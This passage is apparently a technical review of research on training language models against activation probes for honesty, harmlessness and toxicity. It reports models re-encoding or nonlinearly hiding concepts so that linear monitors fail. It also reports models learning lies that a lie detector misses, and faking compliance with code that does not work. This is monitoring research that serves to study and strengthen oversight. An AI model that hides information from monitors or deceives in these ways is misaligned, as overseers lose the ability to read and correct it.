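With a linear readout and fixed activations, the Gradient and Gradient × Input penalties both reach zero only when the readout's weight on z₂ is zero. If a solution with this property performs the task equally well, both penalties select it. Reducing the weight from 2 to 0 removes both penalties, but if the encoder can change too, it can also remove the Gradient × Input penalty by making z₂ zero. The concept is then no longer encoded along v, and a monitor that reads this direction fails. The Gradient penalty puts no pressure on the encoder, because with a linear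 readout it does not depend on z.

### Birds and their backgrounds

Fel and colleagues tested these penalties on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In their version, all 2,066 training images show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the bird and the background predict the labels equally well. They estimated the background direction separately, by showing 64 birds on both backgrounds and taking the difference of means.

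The model was DINOv2, a pretrained image network, with all its weights free to change. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of its accuracies on the four combinations of bird and background, was 51.6% without a penalty and between 93% and 97.7% with the reliance penalties at the last layer. The original background direction's AUROC stayed near 1.0 with the Gradient penalty but fell close to chance with the penalties that gave the highest accuracy.

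When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the model re-encoded the background, as the small network had, and the difference-of-means direction for the background moved away from the original during training. Accuracy improved, but the model could still use the background along the new direction. When the direction was recomputed every 50 steps and the penalty moved to it, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 500 or 5,000 steps between updates, reliance on the background grew back in the interval, and accuracy temporarily dropped after each update.

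With Gradient × Input and regular updates, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each type of bird. Fel and colleagues call this erasure, because the encoder stops representing the background rather than encoding it elsewhere. The original direction then predicted the background at close to chance. The erasure was only partial, because refitted linear and nonlinear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98, which means a good deal of the information remained. In ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, the background stayed linearly readable throughout training with the same penalty.

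A small change to the training procedure prevents this loss of readability. Fel and colleagues blocked the part of the gradient that reaches the encoder through z·v, so training could reduce the Gradient × Input penalty only by making the readout rely less on the concept. The background then stayed as readable along the original direction as it was without a penalty. As they let more of this gradient through, readability held steady until a threshold and then dropped abruptly. The threshold was lower for stronger penalties.

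### A code that no linear probe reads

The third outcome on Waterbirds came from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), an erasure method designed to defeat linear classifiers. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same whether the concept is present or absent. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can then achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for logistic loss or any other convex loss. They also prove the converse, that the averages must be equal if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

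The main step of the proof is that, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average activation. If the two classes have the same average activation, the classifier gives the same output for both averages, so its overall loss can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and a concept can remain in the activations in a form they cannot detect. Take c and x from the earlier example, each +1 or −1, and suppose the activation contains c and the product c·x, but not x itself.

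| c | x | Stored product c·x | Product times c |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Whether x is +1 or −1, c and the product c × x are each +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so both average 0. Any weighted sum of the two therefore has the same average for both values of x, and a linear probe learns nothing about x. Multiplying the product by c recovers x exactly, because c × c × x = x.

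A neural network can do this multiplication with absolute values. For numbers that are +1 or −1, the product of a and b equals

(|a + b| − |a − b|)/2

With a = 1 and b = −1, this gives (0 − 2)/2 = −1. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks can compute absolute values because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). One layer can therefore hide x by computing c·x, and a later layer can recover x by multiplying the result by c.

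This explains why only a nonlinear probe could still read the background at layer 9 of DINOv2 after Fel and colleagues applied LEACE there. The average activations for land and water backgrounds were the same, but the activations spread in different directions around those averages. The product example has the same pattern. When x is +1, c and the product always have the same sign, and when x is −1, they always have opposite signs. Fel and colleagues do not claim that the image model stored an exact product.

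An AUROC slightly different from 0.5 does not contradict the LEACE theorem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking examples by score can be informative even when those with and without the concept have the same average score. For example, if four examples with the concept score 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four without it all score 0, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.25. The paper also notes that LEACE makes the averages exactly equal only on the data used to fit it.

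He and colleagues examined a related weakness, in which a concept that a linear probe can't read across a whole dataset is still readable within part of it. In the table, for example, a linear probe fails on all four rows together but works perfectly on the two rows where c is +1, because there the product equals x. They used LEACE to erase attributes of celebrity faces from the activations of four image models. Testing 85 pairs of attributes, they found that the erased attribute was still linearly readable among images with the same value of the other attribute. They could also still detect chest tubes in X-rays of patients with the same diagnosis. So if a refitted honesty probe fails on all conversations together, a developer could also try fitting one for each type of conversation.

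### How often to refit the projection

If a model re-encodes a concept along a new linear direction, an obvious response is to find and remove that direction too. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one ReLU layer before the projection that removes the direction and another after it. They recomputed the projection every K steps and varied K. They scored probes by R², the share of the concept's variation that a probe predicts, which is 0 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one.

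When refits were 20 or more steps apart, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding of the concept, and a linear probe reached an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. A newly fitted erasure then reduced accuracy to about 0.50, below the 0.652 possible without the concept, because it also removed some of the core features.

With refits every 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe's R² was at most 0.014, but a small neural network could still predict the concept with an R² of 0.99. Accuracy after a fresh erasure was 0.80, close to the best possible accuracy with the concept, 0.806. The model was still using the concept as much as before, through a nonlinear code that the linear probe did not detect and the projection did not remove.

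A linear encoding grows quickly because the head already reads the direction along which it forms, but every refit removes it. A nonlinear encoding grows slowly at first because it helps only if the later layer can decode it, and training does little to teach the later layer to do so while the encoding is weak. Refits don't remove the nonlinear encoding, though, so if they are frequent enough, the linear encoding stays weak and the nonlinear one eventually becomes dominant.

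Refitting strengthens this code, which is already present before training. A ReLU layer that receives both c and x produces something like their product even with random weights. In an untrained version of the network, a nonlinear probe predicted the concept with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95 after the linear encoding was removed.

The results for different values of K come from a single random seed, and the boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not a general rule. In a separate experiment with five seeds and refits every 20 steps, the network first rebuilt the linear encoding, as in the single-seed result, but by step 600 to 800 it had switched to the nonlinear code in every run. By the end, the linear probe's R² just before a refit was between 0.12 and 0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.95 to 0.96. The outcome therefore depends on both how long training lasts and how often the developer refits.

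Whether the network encodes the concept nonlinearly also depends on the layers after the projection. When the researchers removed the later ReLU layer and kept only the linear head, the network could not use the nonlinear code. Repeated refits then removed so much of the core features that accuracy fell to chance. Similarly, on Waterbirds, applying LEACE at the last layer and refitting it at every step produced no sign of a nonlinear code, which Fel and colleagues attribute to the linear readout that followed. In ResNet-50, the background's encoding moved towards the direction that separated the two types of bird, and the cosine between the encoding and that direction rose from 0.14 to 0.44. The two-layer model predicts this entanglement with core features.

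Fel and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour as well as probing it. The developer applies a fresh erasure and compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible without the concept. If the model's accuracy is much higher, it must still be using the concept in some form. This comparison would be difficult for honesty, because nobody knows how well a language model could do its tasks without any information about what is true.

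### From backgrounds to honesty

None of these experiments involves honesty, and the networks are much simpler than a chatbot. The derivation would apply to honesty only if information about whether an answer is false or misleading helped the model do well in training. This is likely for information about truth, which helps a model answer questions correctly. It is also likely for information about deception whenever training rewards some deceptive answers, because tracking what to hide from the user then helps the model. If the information did not help, the average of error × x would be zero and training would not push the model to re-encode it.

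A penalty can also make an honesty probe fail even if the model doesn't re-encode the concept. Most honesty probes use logistic regression, whose direction can differ from the one along which activations change with the concept. Least-squares probes have the same problem. When Fel and colleagues projected out the direction of a least-squares probe in the residual network, another linear probe could still read the concept perfectly, and task accuracy did not change. On Waterbirds with a fixed encoder, penalising reliance along the difference-of-means direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a logistic-regression direction. So if the original probe fails after training against it, the concept may not have moved, and the training may have blocked only the direction that probe used.

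The nonlinear code is the most worrying of the three outcomes for linear monitoring. Fel and colleagues found little sign of it in the language models they trained, even when they refitted the training probe after every update. One possible reason is that they trained these models with a penalty, which can leave part of the linear encoding in place, whereas the projection in the small network removed it completely at every refit.

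Re-encoding, erasure and a product code may not be the only possibilities. Fel and colleagues note that a model could combine the concept with several other features, or spread it across layers or tokens. A nonlinear probe on a single activation would miss a concept spread across several tokens, so a developer would need a monitor that reads those tokens together.

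## Training through a probe that is refitted at every step

If training penalises one fixed direction, the model can encode the concept in other directions, so a natural remedy is to refit the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models in two experiments, one to make them less harmful and one to make them more honest. The honesty experiment used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

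### One step of training

Before training, the researchers fit a probe to labelled answers. For honesty, these come from the part of Liars' Bench that contains instructed lies. Every token in an answer gets the label of the whole answer. Training then repeats five operations:

1. The current model writes answers to 16 prompts, eight of the harmful or dishonest kind and eight of the harmless or honest kind.
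2. The probe scores the activation of each token in the answers.
3. A loss function turns the scores into a penalty, to which the researchers add a KL penalty.
4. Gradient descent updates a low-rank adapter, with gradients passing through the probe.
5. The researchers run the labelled answers through the changed model and refit the probe.

A positive score z means that the probe classifies the token as harmful or dishonest. The loss for the token is

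max(0, 1 + z)

Suppose three tokens score 2, −0.4 and −1.5. Their losses are 3, 0.6 and 0, which average 1.2. The last token's loss is 0 because it is more than one unit on the honest side of the boundary. The loss pushes the other two equally hard because it rises at a constant rate above −1. Libon and colleagues also tried a logistic loss, which keeps pushing tokens that are already on the safe side, and got very similar results on harmfulness.

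The push acts along the probe's weight vector. If the weights are (2, −1) and the constant is −1, an activation of (2, 1) scores 2. Subtracting 0.1 times the weights gives (1.8, 1.1), which scores 1.5. Training changes activations indirectly, by updating the adapter, which affects every token. The same text can therefore get a lower score after an update, and the model may also write different text.

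The KL penalty compares the trained model with the original on 16 ordinary instruction-following exchanges per step. For Qwen3-14B, the penalty has a weight of 16 in the loss. Because the exchanges are benign, it does little to directly constrain how the model answers harmful requests.

Each refit uses new activations but the same texts and labels, so the probe may still miss new kinds of lies that the labelled answers don't include.

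### Single probes and polytopes

A single linear probe divides activations with one flat boundary, which doesn't work if honest answers fall between two kinds of dishonest ones. Suppose honest activations are near 0 along some direction, while exaggerations are near 3 and denials near −3. Any cut-off that separates the exaggerations from the honest answers puts the denials on the honest side.

Two probes can handle this case. One computes x − 1.5 and the other computes −x − 1.5, where x is the position along the direction. An honest answer at 0 scores −1.5 on both, while an exaggeration scores +1.5 on one probe and a denial scores +1.5 on the other. The detector flags an activation if any probe scores it above 0, so the region it classifies as honest is a polytope, meaning a region with flat sides.

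Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, introduced this detector for safety. They used the polytope to move unsafe activations back into the safe region during generation, without changing the model's weights. When they fit the polytope, a safe example has to be inside every side by some margin, while an unsafe example only has to be outside the one side assigned to it. Their version first passes the activation through a linear layer and a ReLU, which makes the detector nonlinear.

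Libon and colleagues compare single-probe and polytope detectors, each with and without the nonlinear layer. Their main polytope has 16 sides. On Mistral 7B, varying the number of sides from 1 to 64 made little difference to the trade-off between harmfulness and usefulness.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The researchers ran each detector in three regimes. A frozen probe keeps its original weights throughout training. A continuously updated probe starts each refit from its current weights, and a retrained probe starts each refit from scratch.

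The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the refusal direction so that it would comply with harmful requests. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which rates how much an answer helps with a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness scores on the prompts used to track training stayed above 0.40.

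The table shows harmfulness on ClearHarm, a separate set of requests, for the single linear probe and the nonlinear polytope. The AUROC columns show how well a newly fitted linear probe, at its best layer, separated harmful from harmless answers in the same models.

| Detector in training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: new probe's AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: new probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
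| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

Refitting the probe made a much larger difference than the choice of detector. The table also shows that a good score from a new probe is no evidence that the training worked. Harmfulness was about as readable in the models trained through a frozen probe, which still complied with many harmful requests, as in the models that had largely stopped complying.

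Small differences between the scores mean little. The Llama model trained with an updated probe had a harmfulness score of 0.22, but when Libon and colleagues scored the same model again for another experiment, it got 0.35.

Frozen probes failed mainly because training lowered the average score for harmful and harmless answers alike, until the harmful ones were also on the safe side of the boundary. Suppose harmful answers average +1 and harmless ones −1. If training subtracts 3 from every score, the averages become −2 and −4. A harmful token with the average score of −2 then has a loss of max(0, 1 − 2) = 0, even though the two averages are still 2 apart.

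Refitting the probe would put the boundary halfway between the new averages, at −3. The harmful token would then score +1 again and have a loss of 2, so a uniform shift would lower the loss for at most one step. To keep the loss low, training has to bring the activations of the model's answers closer to those of harmless text. Over training, the updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so they were adjusting to more than a uniform shift in the activations.

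The retrained probes worked about as well as the updated ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on starting from the probe's old weights. However, in the models trained with retrained probes, harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers. These models were also less resistant to abliteration, an attack that searches for refusal directions and removes them. Abliteration raised harmfulness by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four, compared with a change of −0.03 to +0.07 in the models trained with updated probes.

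Libon and colleagues also compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO) on Mistral. With 750 preference pairs, DPO reduced harmfulness on plain requests to 0.15, compared with 0.06 for training with the updated probe. The gap was much larger when an attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue, with the DPO model scoring 0.66 and the probe-trained model 0.03. With 5,000 pairs, DPO improved to 0.27.

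### An earlier attempt with toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had already passed gradients through a frozen probe. They fine-tuned a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training on 10,000 toxic online comments. Their training loss was the usual next-token loss plus a penalty equal to the probe's estimated probability that the text was toxic. They wanted to let a model learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

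The penalty had very little effect. Before fine-tuning, 22% of the model's responses to toxic comments were toxic. Fine-tuning raised this to 38% without the penalty and 35% with it. With 100 test prompts, that difference is three responses, well within the sampling error of about 13 percentage points either way. Training against ten probes in turn also gave 35%.

Probe performance hardly declined. After training, the AUROC of the probe in the penalty was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, while newly fitted probes scored 0.973 and 0.958. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the probe's scores mostly fell together, so lowering the threshold would restore much of its accuracy. Libon and colleagues later observed the same kind of shift with frozen probes, under training that changed the model's behaviour more.

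Wehner and Fritz also used probes without passing gradients through them. They sampled five responses to each comment from the model and made a DPO pair, with the lowest-scoring response on the probe as preferred and the highest-scoring as rejected. This reduced toxicity from 23% to 14%. Using an ordinary text classifier to choose the pairs reduced it to 11%, but a new probe fitted to the resulting model had an AUROC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 when the probe chose the pairs and 0.992 when ten probes chose them together.

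Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferences based on a probe encourage the model to keep the features that the probe reads. This is possible, but the DPO loss receives only the two texts and their probabilities, regardless of which scorer ranked them. The result may also be due to chance, since the study has a single training run per condition and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy. At a toxicity rate of 11%, a hundred responses contain only eleven toxic ones, which is very few for estimating an AUROC.

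### Honesty on MASK

Toxicity is easy to recognise in text, so a probe adds little there. Dishonesty is a better test, and Libon and colleagues measured it with MASK. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced this benchmark in *The MASK Benchmark* to separate lies from mistakes. They give a model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, then ask it neutral questions to establish what it believes. An answer given under pressure is a lie if it contradicts that belief. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evades the question, or has no consistent belief about it, does not lose points.

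Qwen3-14B scored 0.47 before training and between 0.63 and 0.75 after training with continuously updated detectors. The selected models kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

Libon and colleagues used 100 MASK prompts. If the prompts are a random sample, the standard error of a score p is

√(p(1 − p)/100)

The standard error of 0.47 is 0.05, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. The standard error of a gain is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two values being compared.

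| Detector in training | Honesty score | 95% interval | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.37–0.57 | – |
| Linear probe | 0.63 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.16 (0.02–0.30) |
| Nonlinear polytope | 0.70 | 0.61–0.79 | 0.23 (0.10–0.36) |
| Linear polytope | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.28 (0.15–0.41) |

These figures support a real improvement for all three detectors, though for the single probe it could be very small. They don't establish which detector is best, because the linear polytope's lead of 0.12 over the single probe has an interval from −0.01 to 0.25, which includes zero. The calculation treats the models' answers as independent, but all the models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably give narrower intervals.

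The choice of checkpoint is a less visible problem. The researchers evaluated the model after each training step and selected the most honest version that had kept 95% of its usefulness, using the same 100 prompts as for the final score. Picking the best of many noisy measurements exaggerates the result. If ten checkpoints all had a true honesty of 0.60 and independent errors of 0.05, the highest score would average about 0.675. The exaggeration is likely smaller here, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and share the same prompts, but it could account for a good part of the single probe's gain. In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers chose checkpoints on one set of prompts and also tested them on another. They could easily have done the same for honesty, since MASK has 1,000 public examples.

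The gains also varied by category. The counts here are inferred from the reported shares for each category, which match whole numbers of prompts that add up to 100. On prompts about well-known facts, the model trained with the single probe improved from 17 honest answers out of 21 to all 21. On prompts that ask for made-up statistics, it stayed at 6 out of 10, while the model trained with the nonlinear polytope reached 9.

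The judge also introduces error. In a check of 150 examples, Ren and colleagues found that their automated pipeline agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. Libon and colleagues used a different model as the judge.

Even so, the improvement looks large next to the gains from simpler methods. Ren and colleagues raised the honesty of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points by adding a system prompt that asks for honest answers. Training adapters to make the activations more like those produced by honest prompts raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Both models are much older than Qwen3-14B, so the comparison is rough. Running Qwen3-14B with an honest system prompt would show how much of the gain requires a probe.

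### What the model learned to do

In one example from the paper, the system prompt tells the model to follow instructions completely, and the user asks for a social media post proving that the earth is flat. The original model lists ten supposed proofs, while the model trained with the linear probe writes a post that goes through the flat-earth arguments and rejects them. In another example, the model plays a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology, and a user asks whether members have targeted critics. The original model answers "no" and the trained model answers "yes". Both models answer "yes" when they are not under pressure.

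In the third example, a user asks for an article arguing that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed. The model trained with the polytope objects that the fossil evidence is overwhelming, but it gives the number of fossil specimens as "hundreds" in one sentence and as over 30 later. MASK checks only one proposition, here whether the animal existed, so an answer can count as honest and still be careless or wrong about everything else.

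Evasion would also have raised the score, but Libon and colleagues report that the answers remained coherent and relevant, and that the model typically challenged a false premise or admitted something that the original had concealed.

The training examples don't show exactly what the model learned. The probes were fitted to instructed lies, in which the model both says something false and obeys an instruction to do so. Penalising the probes' scores could teach a model not to state falsehoods, or only to disobey instructions to state them. Either would produce the same answer to the flat-earth prompt. The model's behaviour would differ when it has its own reason to lie and nobody has asked it to, which is also where earlier detectors did worst.

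### How much monitorability survives

Libon and colleagues conclude that their training does not undermine later monitoring. They fitted new linear probes to the selected honesty-trained models, and at the best layer the probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 in the original model. When Fel and colleagues likewise refitted a probe after every update, a small network switched to a nonlinear code, but no such switch is apparent in Libon and colleagues' models.

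These results are for refitted probes. When Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment, the original probe did much worse after training. The layer can also vary, because the figure is the best over all layers. A developer can pick that layer with good labels, but not by relying on an existing monitor.

The test also used new examples from the same distribution as the probes' training data. This is the easiest case because all the lies follow from the same kind of instruction. Libon and colleagues therefore applied probes fitted on instructed lies to three other sets, each with 100 honest and 100 dishonest examples.

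| Test data for dishonesty | Original model | After training with probe | After training with polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, as used to fit the probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The original model's answers to the fine-tuning prompts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game of convincing the user | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The near-perfect result on the convincing game is encouraging because neither the probes nor the fine-tuning used that data. In the earlier study of Mistral-Small, logistic regression did much worse on the same game. Libon and colleagues chose the best layer after seeing the results, which probably helped their probes but is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

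The researchers measured the gain in honesty on MASK, where the probes were mediocre from the start. With 100 examples per class, an AUROC around 0.73 has a sampling error of about ±0.07, so the drop to 0.69 could be noise or a real loss.

An AUROC of 0.73 is also a weak basis for a monitor. If honest and dishonest scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers would catch about 7% of lies. With an AUROC of 0.99, it would catch about 83%. So the experiment shows that the probe detected lies told under pressure poorly both before and after training. A probe fitted on MASK answers might do much better, as probes fitted on part of each test dataset did in earlier studies.

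None of these tests shows whether a probe can catch the lies that the trained model still tells. The most honest version still lied on about 25 of the 100 MASK prompts, and a developer would want to know whether the probe scores those lies higher than the model's honest answers. If training has mostly removed the lies that the probe detects well, the remaining ones may be harder to detect than the old examples suggest.

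### Evasive and broken answers

The harmfulness experiments had much stranger side effects than the honesty experiment. Explicit refusals of dangerous requests, which people usually expect from harmlessness training, made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models with updated probes. Instead, the models changed the subject, gave answers that only appeared to comply, or produced broken text.

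When asked about a bomb, one Llama model gave a dessert recipe. On average, a newly fitted probe scored the recipe as harmless, and its highest scores were on the word "bomb". When asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, a model announced a strategy and then counted from 1 to 61. Broken text was especially common in Mistral.

The loss explains this fairly well. It penalizes certain activations but doesn't specify what a good answer would be, and a list of numbers can avoid those activations as well as a polite refusal can. The KL penalty does not help much, because it covers only benign exchanges. The models refused at most 6% of safe questions that sound dangerous.

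The pretended compliance also matters for honesty. When asked for a script that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone's computer, a model claimed to provide one, but the script called functions that don't exist. The answer was harmless but misrepresented its contents. Training against one undesirable property can therefore encourage another that the probe does not measure, so a developer who penalises harmfulness this way should also test whether the model has become more deceptive.

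The improvements may not last through further training. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned four of their Llama models on 400 harmless conversations for 75 optimisation steps. In the model trained with an updated polytope, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the other three also lost their safety. Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that further fine-tuning overrides the small adapter update, but they did not test this. They ran the experiment only on Llama, so it is unknown whether the honesty gains in Qwen3-14B would last any longer.

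## Using the probe score as a reward, without gradients through the probe

Backpropagating through a probe during training changes the activations that the probe scores, which can leave the original probe unable to read the model. A developer can avoid this direct pressure on the activations by using the score only as a reward or to choose between answers. The score is then attached to a finished text, much like a human rating.

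### Two ways to lower the same penalty

Suppose a model answers a question with a lie half the time and the truth half the time. A probe scores the lie 2 and the truth 0, and the penalty is the average score, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Training can halve the penalty by making the lie half as likely (0.25 × 2 = 0.5). Training can also halve the penalty without reducing how often the model lies, by changing the model's activations so that the same lie scores only 1 (0.5 × 1 = 0.5).

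The gradient of the penalty contains a term for each of these changes. The average score is a sum over all the texts the model might write, in which each text contributes its probability π times its score s. By the product rule, the gradient of π × s is s∇π + π∇s. Because ∇π equals π∇log π, the whole gradient is

average(s × ∇log π) + average(∇s)

where both averages are over texts that the model writes. The part with ∇log π, which one could call the text term, is the ordinary policy gradient with its sign reversed, because a high score is now bad. It changes how likely each text is. The part with ∇s, the activation term, changes the score of a text that stays the same.

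Fel and colleagues compare training methods using a more general version of this formula that scores each token separately. The refitted-probe training of Libon and colleagues includes the activation term. Detaching the score removes this term, because the software then treats the score as a constant when it computes gradients.

Even with detaching, the score of a given text can change during training, because every update changes the model's weights and so slightly changes the activations the text produces. Nothing pushes these changes towards lower scores, but they can make the probe less accurate, as in ordinary drift. If some kind of lie happens to score lower after an update, the text term will then make that kind of lie more likely.

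Scoring the text with a frozen earlier copy of the model closes this gap. The model in training generates the text, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores that copy's activations. The score then depends only on the text, so ∇s is exactly zero.

| Activations scored | Gradient through the score | What the penalty pushes on | Score of a given text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's | Yes | Text and activations | Falls as training changes the activations |
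| Current model's | No | Text | Can drift |
| Frozen copy's | None exists | Text | Constant |

A frozen copy needs memory for a second model and extra computation to process every text. It can also miss lies about things that only the trained model has learned. It stabilises the reward, but the trained model's own activations can still drift, so the original probe may no longer work on them.

### Choosing between answers

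An early version of the idea did not train the language model at all. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Reward models often favour such agreement because human raters do. They therefore fitted a linear probe for sycophancy to the activations of the reward model itself and subtracted its score:

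new reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

They chose λ so that the subtracted term varied three quarters as much as the original reward among answers to the same prompt. A chat model then wrote up to 32 reviews of each poem, and they kept the review with the highest reward.

The researchers measured sycophancy by comparing reviews for users who said they liked the poem with reviews for users who said they disliked it. Choosing from more reviews made the model's praise depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, and less with the new one. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot damage the probe, but the model remains as sycophantic as before when its answers aren't filtered.

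### Rewards for admitting and correcting mistakes

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT using probe scores as rewards to reduce hallucinations (unsupported factual claims). Most hallucinations are presumably honest mistakes, so these probes are closer to measures of the model's uncertainty than to lie detectors.

The researchers collected long answers to factual questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, find and check the claims in them. They fitted one probe to locate claims and another to estimate how likely each claim was to be a hallucination. When that estimate is high, the system prompts the model, in a separate conversation, to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and the corrections. All four probes use attention to combine activations from several tokens, so they are somewhat more complex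 than linear probes.

During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The original Gemma also rated, in words, how legible and how relevant each response was, and the reward was the probe's score multiplied by these ratings. Multiplying them makes it hard for a response to get a high reward from the probe alone. For example, a response with a probe score of 0.9 but a legibility of 0.1 gets a reward of at most 0.09.

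After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes in its first draft. Another 13 came from retracting or correcting claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and using the reward probes to help pick one. The original model already achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so training on the reward accounts for much less than the full 58%.

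However, computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost only about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. They also checked that the model had not just become vaguer. Its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims after training, compared with 63.6 before.

One test of whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model used them to pick the best of 32 responses, reading either the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's own. The chosen responses corrected or retracted almost the same share of hallucinations in both cases. This is encouraging because these probes had supplied the reward during training. However, the test used a single training run, and picking the best response requires only a good ranking, so the test would have missed a shift that added the same amount to every score.

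The evidence on the hallucination detector is harder to interpret. The detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data from the original model. On the trained model, at a fixed threshold, 85–88% of the claims it flagged were real hallucinations, and it caught 56–61% of all hallucinations. But the second test also depended on another probe to find the claims, and the researchers give no matching figures for the original model, so the missed hallucinations can't be attributed to training.

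Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the desired behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they note that more training might change this.

### Lie detectors that influence the labels

Even when a frozen copy of the model scores its answers, the model may learn to write lies that score well. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this happens. They built the dataset that Hollinsworth and colleagues later used, which is about disclosing or hiding sensitive information. It has about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer.

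In their scenario, most human raters are cheap and prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth. A few expensive raters recognise lies. A linear lie detector, which reads the original model's activations, decides which answers the expensive raters should check. Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters by assigning a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

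e^(value of A) / (e^(value of A) + e^(value of B))

so an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected one only 12% of the time. The detector influences nothing except these labels.

Llama models were then trained on the labels in one of two ways. The first was DPO, which learns directly from the labelled pairs. The second was to fit a reward model to the labels, then train on the reward model's scores with a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

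The detector's accuracy made the largest difference with GRPO. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8 of 100 sampled answers from the trained model were deceptive. The great majority were deceptive when it caught less than about 70%, and the detector missed most of them.

That threshold is surprising given the values assigned to the answers. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. This is more than the truth's value of 1 only if t is below one third. GRPO produced mostly deceptive models at much higher detection rates, so training must have favoured the kinds of lies that the detector misses.

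A stronger KL penalty pushed deception towards zero when the detector caught about 70% of lies, because the penalty kept the model close to a fairly honest reference model. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector caught about 90%.

DPO was safer than GRPO, with deception rates below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave suggest this is because DPO trains on existing answers, so the model doesn't learn by trial and error which lies earn a high reward. They recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and an additional monitor that isn't used for labelling.

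Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the GRPO-style training on models with up to 405 billion parameters. A fixed KL coefficient allows different amounts of change in models of different sizes, so they adjusted the coefficient during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in the largest. This seems to be partly because larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and the KL constraint kept them close to that starting point.

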